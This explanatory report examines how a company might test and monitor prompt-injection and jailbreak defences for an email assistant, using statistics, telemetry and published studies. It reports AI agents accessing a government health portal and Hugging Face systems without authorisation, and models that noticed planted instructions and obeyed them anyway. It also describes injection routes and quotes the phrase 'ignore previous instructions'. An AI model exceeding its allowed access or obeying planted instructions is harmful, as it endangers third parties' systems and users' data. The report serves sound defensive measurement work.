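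The classifier is harder to categorize. If it runs on the company's own servers, engineers can prove that it hasn't changed, but attackers will have changed their methods. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and didn't update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The attacks dated from 2023, and the researchers assumed that nobody had designed them to beat this detector, so a determined attacker could probably make a fixed classifier outdated much faster.

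The PCAOB also tells auditors to re-establish the baseline after a while and to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. New hidden variants would likewise make the classifier's tests harder to predict.

### Setting a pass rule for random outputs

If a fixed attack fails in ten reruns out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 29 reruns without a success to bring that bound down to about 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

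Requiring every test to pass causes the opposite problem. Suppose the suite has 200 tests and each attack still works on the model 1% of the time, which the company accepts because the permission rule blocks the resulting message. If engineers run each test once, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will fail, even if the system hasn't changed. A gate that allows no failures would block most sound releases. Engineers would soon learn to rerun the suite until it passed, which would take seven or eight tries on average.

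*Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends running each test three to five times and counting it as passed only if every run passes. All safety tests must pass, while tests of ordinary quality have a threshold such as 95%. Separating the two is sensible, but three to five runs per test works poorly for attacks that succeed only some of the time. Five clean runs are consistent with an attack that succeeds 45% of the time. The rule would also block almost every release if each of 200 attacks still succeeded in 1% of runs.

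*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 20 to 50 runs for regression tests and 50 to 100 for adversarial ones. It also describes a test that passes 85% to 95% of the time as "flaky but acceptable". That may be fine for a test of whether the assistant summarises mail well, but a 90% pass rate on a stored attack means the attack works one time in ten.

Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". By his calculation, detecting a ten-point drop in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, so testing 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time. Testers can save money by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is clear, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. He was evaluating his own tool, on tasks such as customer support rather than attacks.

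The hypothetical company could apply the same idea in two stages. The table compares four rules on two releases. In the sound release, every attack succeeds 1% of the time. In the other, one attack succeeds half the time and the rest still succeed 1% of the time. The calculations assume runs are independent.

| Rule for 200 tests | Blocks the sound release | Blocks the release with a regression |
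|---|---|---|
| One run each, any failure blocks | 87% | 93% |
| Five runs each, any failure blocks | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Five runs each, 18 or more failures in total block | about 1% | about 7% |
| Five runs each, then 59 more for each test that failed, four or more failures in those 59 block | about 3% | about 97% |

The first rule blocks both releases about equally often, so its verdict is nearly useless. The third rarely blocks a sound release, but it can miss a single broken test because the total barely changes. The two-stage rule distinguishes the releases and needs about 1,600 runs for a sound release, compared with 11,800 if every test ran 59 times. It is weaker at detecting small regressions. An attack that now works 10% of the time has only a 41% chance of triggering the second stage.

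The company should apply this rule only to the model and use severity tiers for the rest. When engineers test the permission rule, one run per variant is enough, and any message to an unapproved recipient blocks the release. If an instruction only makes the assistant end a summary with "pineapple", engineers can log the failure and release anyway.

Engineers also need a fixed baseline. Sangfor releases a new version of its filter only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls when the filter misses attacks or blocks harmless messages. Because the rule compares each version only with the one before it, six updates could lower the score on an old threat by up to 30 points without breaking the rule. In practice, the score on the first threat stayed above 95 in all six rounds that Ming and colleagues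 report. The invented company should still compare each release with the original baseline as well as the previous release.

### Whether repairs carry over to new attacks

A repair is much more useful if it also stops attacks that the engineers haven't seen. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving defences one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each example, and the researchers used them to retrain an input filter. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions of those strategies, such as requests in Morse code when the filter had seen only other codes.

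Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the filter was retrained without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The researchers also tested filters that search for fixed text patterns, which worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against altered ones.

Ming and colleagues applied a similar approach to a commercial product. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 newly discovered gaps, typically in 16 to 24 hours instead of the 40 to 90 hours staff had needed. It failed twice on an attack in a less common language, and staff took over. The retrained filter scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks it had not seen in training. Each of these was the same kind of attack as one of the repaired jailbreaks.

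The repairs helped much less with a different kind of attack. The original filter scored 58 on requests disguised as mathematical notation. It scored 69 after five rounds of retraining on other threats, and reached 97 only after a round aimed at this disguise. Sangfor employees co-wrote the study, but this result is more believable because it doesn't make the product look good.

Other filters have similar gaps. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same kind of request when disguised in three unfamiliar ways.

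Two studies are more encouraging. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, almost the same as when its training covered three attack families. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence that kept the success rates of four unfamiliar types of jailbreak below 10%. This defence did especially well when its training attacks had something in common with the new ones. That may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since a "new" attack can involve anything from a different cipher to a different idea.

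Regular retraining has a similar limit. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own past verdicts, its miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3% without any new human labels. This works while attacks change gradually, but the detector missed some attacks that were unlike any earlier ones. The invented company can reasonably expect a good repair to stop close variants of the calendar invitation, but it needs results from the hidden tests to judge how well the repair handles attacks that differ more.

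### Regressions after updates

A newer model isn't always harder to attack. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran the same two automated attacks on three Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful requests per attack. The success rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, a minor update. About two thirds of the additional successes came from the attack that rewords a request persuasively and sends it once. Its success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

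Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the other attack, which tries and refines many wordings, succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests as it had against Fable 5, which a stronger attacker wouldn't explain. The update seems to have made the model safer in one area and weaker in others, and a single overall rate would hide that difference.

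*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine older models with their successors on 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, with the largest rise, 22.8 percentage points, in Grok. The scenarios test whether agents break rules to reach a goal, with no attacker involved, so the results are stronger evidence about the general effects of updates than about attacks.

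By contrast, *JailMeter* (2026) finds that 11 known jailbreak methods generally succeed less often on newer GPT and Llama models. The findings are compatible if developers train new models to resist published attacks, since a model can improve against those and still be vulnerable to others.

Fine-tuning can also cause regressions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by language models, cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training more in some categories than in others. If the invented company fine-tunes its model on old customer emails, it should rerun the whole suite, not just the tests that involve customers. The same study found that in some model families, security got worse in the middle versions and then recovered. Comparing only the first and latest versions would miss that dip.

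### How a passing suite can mislead

Tuning a filter to the stored attacks may not make it much better at recognising attacks in general. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the filter Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public test prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones. The public prompts were more openly harmful, so the new ones may also have been harder to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop, from a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data to zero on 200 unfamiliar prompts. But those 200 prompts are harmful requests rather than injected instructions, and the filter's developers may not have designed it to catch them.

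Stored attacks can also fail against a new model because they exploited the old model's quirks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) generated fresh attacks for each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2 and 33.7% against Gemma 3, although the study repeated each measurement only three times. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A company that replayed its Gemma 2 attacks against Gemma 3 would probably have seen nearly all of them fail, and might have wrongly concluded that the new model was safer. The invented company therefore needs fresh adaptive attacks as well as the suite after changing models.

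Some tests stop being informative because every version passes them. Franco sent Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost 47,000 requests each in fixed disguises, such as ciphers, and at most 0.2% succeeded. With success rates this close to zero, the test can barely show whether the next version is better.

Such tests are worth keeping because an attack that has stopped working can start again, as the calendar invitation did in June. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* takes the strict view that engineers should only ever add regression tests. To reduce the number of test runs, the company could keep every test but run the ones that always pass less often, for example monthly and after each change of model. It should leave the tests that always pass out of its headline figure.

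Even an accurately reported pass rate can rise while security stays the same. If the suite grows from 200 tests to 500 and the same 20 attacks keep working, the pass rate rises from 90% to 96%. This is likely to happen, because engineers usually add a test after repairing the weakness it covers, so most new tests pass from the start. A more useful figure is the share of hidden attack variants that each repair stopped on their first run.

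## Collecting attack telemetry and measuring what it misses

A regression suite only replays known attacks, so the invented company needs attack telemetry from the live email assistant to learn what attackers are sending now. But telemetry leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, so the company also has to estimate how many it missed.

### What to record

An investigator should be able to follow a hostile email from its arrival to the reviewer's decision. OWASP recommends logging each input with the detection signals it set off, the versions of the model and its standing instructions, every tool call, and whether the access rules permitted or denied the action. Reviewers should log their decisions too, with the time and their reasons. For the email assistant, the company would need these records:

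| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Each message's ID, sender and route, such as email, calendar invitation or shared file | Does the classifier check every route that attackers use? |
| Versions of the model, its standing instructions, the classifier and the permission rule | Which release did the attacker face? |
| The classifier's score, including scores for mail it let through | How many known attacks would a stricter setting have caught? |
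| Every tool call, with recipients and attachments | Did the model follow a planted instruction? |
| Every decision of the permission rule, approvals as well as refusals | Did the rule run each time? |
| The assistant's output | Did an attack change a summary without using any tool? |
| The reviewer's decision and reasons | Would a second reviewer agree? |
| Times of arrival, flag, alert and decision | How long did the response take? |

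The records need a shared identifier. Without one, engineers may know that the permission rule blocked a message at 14:02, but not which incoming email led the assistant to write it. For files that the assistant looks up, OWASP advises logging which passages the system gave to the model, so that an investigator can trace a planted instruction to its document and then to whoever added or changed that document.

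The log should also record new model versions, rollbacks and changes to the detection rules. If engineers make the classifier less strict, the number of flags will fall, and a reader who doesn't know about the change could conclude that attacks had declined.

The assistant shouldn't be able to edit the log, and neither should the people whose work it records. OWASP suggests tamper-evident records timestamped by an independent service, so that even someone who holds the company's signing key can't backdate an entry. The company has claimed that reviewers decide on at least 95% of alerts within 24 hours, and a reviewer who takes longer has a reason to change the recorded time.

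### What the records cost

Complete logs would duplicate all the staff's mail, including sick notes and salary letters. An attacker who can't get into the mailboxes might try the log instead. To reduce this risk for retrieved documents, OWASP recommends storing identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints calculated from the text) instead of the text itself. The company could keep identifiers, scores and tool calls for every message, and the full text only of messages that a control flags.

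The drawback is that engineers can't search hashes for a new type of attack. They can use a hash to find exact copies of a known email, but changing a single word produces a different hash. If the security team first sees instructions inside scanned attachments in July's telemetry, it can count earlier cases only if those attachments still exist. Most are probably still in the mailboxes, so the company should decide in advance who may search staff mail for them and who has to approve the search.

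The company also has to choose how long to keep the logs. Its claim covers January to June, so if it deletes logs after 90 days, an assessor who arrives on 1 July will find nothing from before April. Keeping logs longer takes more storage, exposes more data if they are stolen and may conflict with privacy law, although some of the legal duties discussed earlier are reasons to keep them longer. One workable compromise is to keep records without message text for a year, and the text of flagged messages for a shorter time unless investigators need it. OWASP recommends suspending routine deletion of evidence that investigators may need.

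### Why blocked attacks are a poor measure of protection

Logs are good evidence that a control ran. If the mail server passed one million messages to the assistant and the classifier recorded scores for only 998,600 (invented figures), the classifier skipped 1,400. These may all be calendar invitations. Engineers can find such a gap even if nobody has attacked the system. They can also use the logs to check whether reviewers handled alerts on time and which attacks people are trying.

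The company can't work out from its logs alone what share of attacks the classifier stops. Suppose 100 hostile emails arrive, the classifier stops 90 and nobody notices the other ten. The logs contain 90 attacks, all blocked, so the classifier appears to stop 100%. A worse classifier that stopped only 40 would also appear to stop 100% if nobody noticed the other 60. The true rate is the number of attacks stopped divided by the number of all attacks, including those nobody noticed.

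The count can change sharply for reasons other than a change in attacks. Microsoft (2026) describes a rule its researchers wrote to find prompt injection in email by checking for invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions from people but not from AI models. The rule matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, which anyone relying on the count would have reported as a sixtyfold increase in prompt injection.

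The researchers read a sample of the messages and found no instructions to an AI assistant. Phishers had put the invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise the words. The first version of the rule had also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. Matches fell sharply after 15 May, but the phishing campaign continued without the invisible characters, so the fall would have been misleading too.

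Other companies' defences can also change the count. Microsoft announced that its email security service would quarantine messages it identifies as prompt injection, with a preview from July 2026. If the invented company's mail passes through such a service, its own classifier will receive fewer attacks even if attackers send just as many. The company would need the provider's counts to tell whether attackers were sending less or the service was catching more.

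### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the assistant receives one million messages over 50 working days and 100 of them are attacks (all figures in this calculation are invented). The classifier catches 90% of the attacks, about the same share as it caught from the company's two testers. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages, the most that its claim allows.

- Real attacks flagged: 100 × 90% = 90
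- Harmless messages flagged: 999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are real: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

The false alarms outnumber the attacks because there are about 10,000 harmless messages for every hostile one, so even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Attacks per million messages | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
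|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

Catching almost every attack barely raises the share of flags that are real attacks, while cutting false alarms by 90% raises it to nearly half. But a stricter requirement for flagging usually makes the classifier miss more attacks, so the company has to measure both the false alarm rate and the miss rate again after any such change.

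At three minutes each, the 1,090 flags in the first row would take reviewers about 55 hours, or just over an hour per working day, which is manageable. The greater danger is that reviewers who see eleven false alarms for every attack will start closing flags without reading them. If the company published all 1,090 flags as "attacks blocked", it would also overstate the number of attacks it had stopped by a factor of about twelve. It should publish only confirmed attacks and group emails that share a template.

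### Measuring detection with seeded attacks

The 90% detection rate in that calculation was an assumption. The company can measure the rate on live traffic by inserting seeded attacks, which are harmless tests that reviewers can't tell apart from real attacks. Each seed asks the assistant to send a dummy file to an outside address that the company secretly owns, so only the dummy file leaves if every control fails.

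In one of Microsoft's worked examples, a fictional logistics company runs simulated attacks every month. Sending 50 in one afternoon would put reviewers on their guard, so its engineers could spread them out further, sending about two a week for six months at irregular times and keeping the list of attacks secret until the end.

In this invented example, the classifier flags 48 of the 50 seeds, and the reviewers recognise 45 of those as attacks. Monitoring as a whole therefore catches 90% of the seeds, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 78% to 97%. If it had caught 450 of 500, the interval would be about 87% to 92%. Both intervals are too narrow if all the seeds come from a few templates.

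By recording each stage separately, the company can see what to repair. The classifier missed two seeds, and reviewers wrongly dismissed three that it had flagged. A better classifier wouldn't have prevented those three errors. Few seeds get far enough to trigger the permission rule's alert, so engineers need to test the alert separately. They can call the send function from a test account, then check that the alert arrives and that someone recognises the attempt.

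The company can also use seeds to estimate roughly how many real attacks occurred in total. It first has to remove the seeds from its attack counts. If reviewers then confirm 90 real attacks in the same period, and monitoring catches 90% of attacks, the true number is about 100 (90 ÷ 0.9). The interval for the detection rate gives a range of about 93 to 115.

This estimate works only if real attacks are about as easy to catch as the seeds. The engineers write seeds using tricks they know, and they probably designed the classifier to catch many of the same tricks. Seeds adapted from emails that beat the classifier in the latest red-team campaign would be harder to catch, but they still wouldn't measure how well the company detects a trick that nobody there has thought of.

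### Estimating unseen attacks from two detectors

A second method uses only real attacks. Alongside the classifier, the company runs a second detector on all incoming mail, a rule that looks for text formatted so that the recipient can't see it. Reviewers discard the false alarms. The classifier has found 120 attacks and the hidden-text rule 90, with 60 on both lists (invented figures), so together they have found 150 different attacks (120 + 90 − 60).

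The overlap gives a clue about the attacks that neither found. The hidden-text rule found 60 of the classifier's 120, or half. If it finds half of all attacks, then its own 90 must be half of the total, which makes 180. As a formula:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = (120 × 90) ÷ 60 = 180

So an estimated 30 attacks got past both detectors. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. With counts this small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 161 to 198 for the total number of attacks.

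The calculation assumes that the detectors err independently, so an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Two text detectors rarely meet this condition. Suppose that another 100 hostile emails (again an invented number) carried their instructions inside pictures, which neither detector can read. The two lists and their overlap wouldn't change, so the estimate would still be 180. But the true total would be 280, with 130 unseen attacks instead of 30.

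Less extreme cases also lower the estimate. If both detectors catch crude attacks easily and struggle with careful ones, they will catch many of the same crude attacks, and a larger overlap produces a smaller estimate.

Other mistakes inflate the estimate. If the classifier removes suspicious mail before the hidden-text rule can examine it, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes far too high. False alarms that reviewers fail to discard have a similar effect, because two different detectors seldom make the same false alarm. Once the company has avoided both mistakes, it should treat the 30 unseen attacks as a probable minimum. The estimate improves if the second source works differently from the first, such as reports from staff who noticed the assistant behaving oddly.

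### What surveys of the open web have found

Telemetry from one company covers only the attackers who targeted it. Surveys of web pages are much broader and give some idea of what attackers use elsewhere, but they have many of the same measurement problems.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Searching for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" produced 27,860 matches. Manual checks that grouped similar cases confirmed 12,075 of these as instructions to an AI system. Most of the false matches were in harmless material, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

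The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. If prompt injection were that rare in email, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag well over a hundred emails for each injection it caught.

Two more sources, which scan internet servers directly, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers confirmed almost every match from these sources, partly because they automatically counted any match in a page's headers (technical information a server sends with the page) as genuine. Confirmation rates therefore depend on the checking rules as well as on how many matches are genuine.

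The total is also a poor measure of how many attackers there are, because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections and one site had 2,180 of them. The most common template, with 3,504 injections, is a request for random numbers. About 4,000 injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and about 3,000 to identify AI bots, compared with roughly 1,500 meant to manipulate someone's reputation. A scan mostly counts accumulated injections rather than new ones, since about two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

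Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They gave 13 models 100 of the pages to summarise, each in four formats, and read all 5,200 results. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 0.2% of runs with the server's raw response. But about a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error because the input was too long for some models, which partly explains the lower rate. In six runs, the model recognised the injection and obeyed it anyway. The invented company therefore can't assume that an attack failed just because its logs show that the model noticed it.

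In April 2026, Google reported its own survey of Common Crawl. A search for known phrases turned up mostly harmless text, including research papers and security articles, so Google had its Gemini model judge the context and then had people check the results. The remaining cases included pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions to keep AI agents away. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were unsophisticated.

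Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as growing interest among attackers, which is plausible. But it published no counts, and the increase may mean little if the counts were small. Common Crawl also excludes most social media and pages behind a login.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint published similar findings in the same week as Google. Forcepoint also flagged pages by known phrases, so all three teams would tend to miss unusually worded instructions. If their lists overlapped heavily, the two-detector formula would suggest that few injections remained undiscovered even if many did, for the same reason that it misses the emails with pictures. Khodayari and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because their search may miss disguised or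 non-English instructions.

Security companies can also search their customers' traffic, which includes material that no public archive contains. For example, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that it found a web page in its telemetry with planted instructions meant to get an advert past an AI reviewer. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has an interest in finding threats, and its customers may not be typical targets.

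Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source. The prompts were often hidden behind a "Summarize with AI" button and came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The researchers counted only prompts with a promotional purpose, so their results don't show that criminals avoid the method. The count also doesn't measure how many people clicked the links or how many assistants followed the prompts.

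The invented company can use all these findings to choose seeds and test cases, but not to estimate how often attackers target its mail, because they may prefer different methods for web pages than for a particular firm's inbox.

### How long detection took in two 2026 incidents

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI got into other organisations' systems. The agents were intruders rather than targets, but the dates illustrate how long an intrusion can be missing from the records of the people responsible for it.

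The first involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and messages later released to Australia's parliament. All dates are in Australian time, including the 18 June date of access given in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

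| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accesses the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |

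The second incident was the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs because of what had happened at Hugging Face. That review, which turned up the Medicare access, covered billions of runs and was possible only because OpenAI had kept the records. The portal's owner hadn't noticed the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Australia's prime minister as saying that the investigation would also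 examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

OpenAI's findings also changed. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI's public statement later that month, as reported by IT-Online, listed credentials among the items the model retrieved. A finding of "no evidence" depends on how much of the record the investigators have examined, so the invented company should always state which logs it searched and when.

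The company's current claim about response time would leave out most of a delay like the one in the Medicare case, because it counts only from when the permission rule blocks a message. In that case, 54 of the 88 days had passed by the first date on which OpenAI's records are known to mention the incident. The company should therefore also measure the time from each hostile email's arrival to its discovery. Delay matters most for attacks that take many attempts. In an example from OWASP, an attacker who needs 10,000 tries and can make only one a minute will take about a week. Reviewers who respond within a day could interrupt that attack, but after eight weeks they could only investigate the damage.

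Reports from outsiders are also telemetry, and they need the same deadlines. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. The invented company could send a test report to its own address, preferably on a Friday evening, and time the reply.

Average detection times are also flawed because they include only attacks that somebody has found. On 1 July, the company will know about the June attacks it found quickly, but not those that take two months to find. It should date its attack count for January to June and count again in the autumn.

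## What the evidence can say about attacks nobody has tried

By July 2027, the invented company will have campaign reports, a regression suite and six months of telemetry, all of which record past attacks. Whether it can infer anything from them about the next attack depends mainly on how that attack differs from the recorded ones.

### Three kinds of novelty

An attack can be new in its wording, its technique or its route into the system. Suppose the known attack puts an instruction to an AI assistant in the notes field of a calendar invitation. An attacker who translates the instruction into Portuguese changes only the wording. An attacker who splits it across three invitations, which the assistant combines when it summarises the week, uses a new technique on the same route. If the company later lets the assistant read voicemail transcripts, an attacker can use a new route by dictating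 the instruction over the phone.

| Evidence | New wording | New technique, known route | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Good, if repairs stop variants that the engineers hadn't seen | Weak | None |
| Red-team campaign | Good, if testers keep revising their wording | Moderate, depending on the testers' skill and time | Only for routes inside the tested boundary |
| Attack telemetry | Moderate, for attacks that monitoring catches | Weak until someone notices an example | None for routes that nobody logs |
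| Direct tests of the permission rule | Good, because wording doesn't affect the rule | Good, for the same reason | Good only if the rule covers every way out |

Attacks on known routes won't reveal new ones, however many attacks there are. To find new routes, the company needs an inventory of everything the assistant reads and every tool that can send something out, and engineers have to update it whenever they add a feature. Statistics can help with new techniques on known routes.

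### Estimating how often an unseen technique will turn up

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how much they have missed. They use the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software in search of flaws. The formula is short:

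chance that the next draw is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of draws

Suppose the company's testers have collected 400 successful attacks on a test copy of the assistant and sorted them into 40 techniques, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next successful attack uses a technique outside those 40 is about 12 ÷ 400, or 3%.

This works because, if we removed each of the 400 attacks in turn, its technique would be missing from the other 399 in 12 cases. An attack drawn at random from this collection therefore has a 3% chance of using a technique that none of the others used.

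The 3% is a share of successful attacks, not the chance that an attack succeeds or the share of techniques still undiscovered. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives a formula that estimates the number of unseen types from the numbers seen once and seen twice. If 12 techniques appear once and six appear twice, the estimate is 12² ÷ (2 × 6), or 12 more techniques. These would be rare, since together they would account for 3% of successful attacks.

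The company can also estimate what more testing would achieve, which helps it decide when to stop. By Böhme's formulas, another 400 successful attacks would reveal seven or eight new techniques and lower the chance that the next successful attack uses a new one from 3% to about 1.1%.

These figures depend on how the testers sort the attacks. The estimate would be 100% if they treated every distinct wording as its own technique, because all 400 would appear once, and zero if they put everything under "hidden instructions". The company should define its techniques before the campaign and have two people sort the attacks independently.

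If no attack in a campaign succeeds, there are no successful attacks to sort, so Böhme counts the program's behaviours instead. For the email assistant, testers could record which tools it uses, in what order, and whether each recipient is approved. Suppose 2,000 hostile emails produce six patterns that each appear only once (invented figures). The estimated chance that the next email produces an unseen pattern is then about 0.3%. Sending a file to a stranger would be an unseen pattern, so its estimated chance can't be higher than that.

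The estimate still works when outputs are random, as long as the tries are independent. Memory that carries over from one test to the next breaks that independence, so Böhme recommends starting every test from exactly the same state.

### Attackers from a different pool

The estimate describes the next draw from the same source, which in the company's example is another attack by these testers or by people with similar skills, tools and habits. For fuzzing, Böhme limits the guarantee to flaws that the scoring can recognise and the fuzzer can reach. If a flaw in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate doesn't include that flaw. The guarantee also applies only to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and a tool that is no more efficient.

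The method can still work when the attacker learns during the campaign. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, which steers towards inputs that reached new parts of the code, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias, which shrank as tests accumulated. But he calls the study preliminary and lists correcting for this kind of learning as an open problem.

An attacker who looks for what the testers missed is a much more serious problem. Suppose someone obtains the company's list of 40 techniques and avoids all of them. Every successful attack will then use an unseen technique, so the relevant figure is 100%, not 3%. Real attackers rarely have the list, but they can guess much of it because companies test for well-known techniques first.

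The company could find all 12 of the estimated unseen techniques and might still face new ones. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, sees no reason to believe that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice. His argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory that no general procedure can decide every meaningful question about what programs do. He recommends that organisations invest in fast repairs and in systems that can withstand a breach.

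Spring's conclusion is compatible with a low Good-Turing estimate. A system could have endlessly many weaknesses, each so rare that together they account for 3% of what ordinary testers find, and an attacker would need only one of them to succeed.

### A bound for ordinary users

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same fraction as an upper bound on the chance that the next user meets a defect nobody has reported. Each draw is an encounter between a real user and a defect in a test version of the software. The fraction is the number of defects reported only once, divided by the total number of reports.

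The estimate is too high on average because each defect adds slightly more to it than to the true risk. A defect with probability p of turning up in any one report adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the average estimate from n reports and p(1 − p)ⁿ to the average true risk.

The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the authors' simulation with 20 equally common defects, it was at least as high as the true risk in 53% of samples of 25 reports, 57% of samples of 50, and 89% of samples of 100. A company with one small sample therefore has little better than an even chance that its estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The authors point out that existing formulas can add a margin for sampling error.

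The bound also requires each report to record a genuine encounter with a defect. A list with one entry per defect doesn't work, because every defect would appear exactly once. The reports must come from one version of the software and from people who use it as future users will. A cosmetic glitch adds as much to the fraction as a crash. The authors have checked the method only on synthetic data, because public defect archives don't record how many users encountered each defect.

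Attack telemetry fits these conditions poorly. Attackers switch tactics when one stops working, and attacks that nobody noticed aren't counted. The method works better for planted instructions that staff encounter by chance, such as promotional text on web pages, than for attacks aimed at the company.

### Constitutional Classifiers, from bounty to automated attack

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show how much the pool of attackers matters. The classifiers screen users' messages to a model and the model's replies. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content.

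In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype against universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report.

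The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours therefore comes from the cautious, low end of that interval. The researchers calibrated the estimate using participants' own reports of their hours, and acknowledge that this may have made it too high.

None of the 113 submitted reports included answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports included answers to more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required the same detail as the unprotected model, no report included answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

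This result strongly supports a narrow claim. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it in that form. Many of the best reports also exploited the automated grading, for instance by getting very long answers that happened to match more of the grader's checklist.

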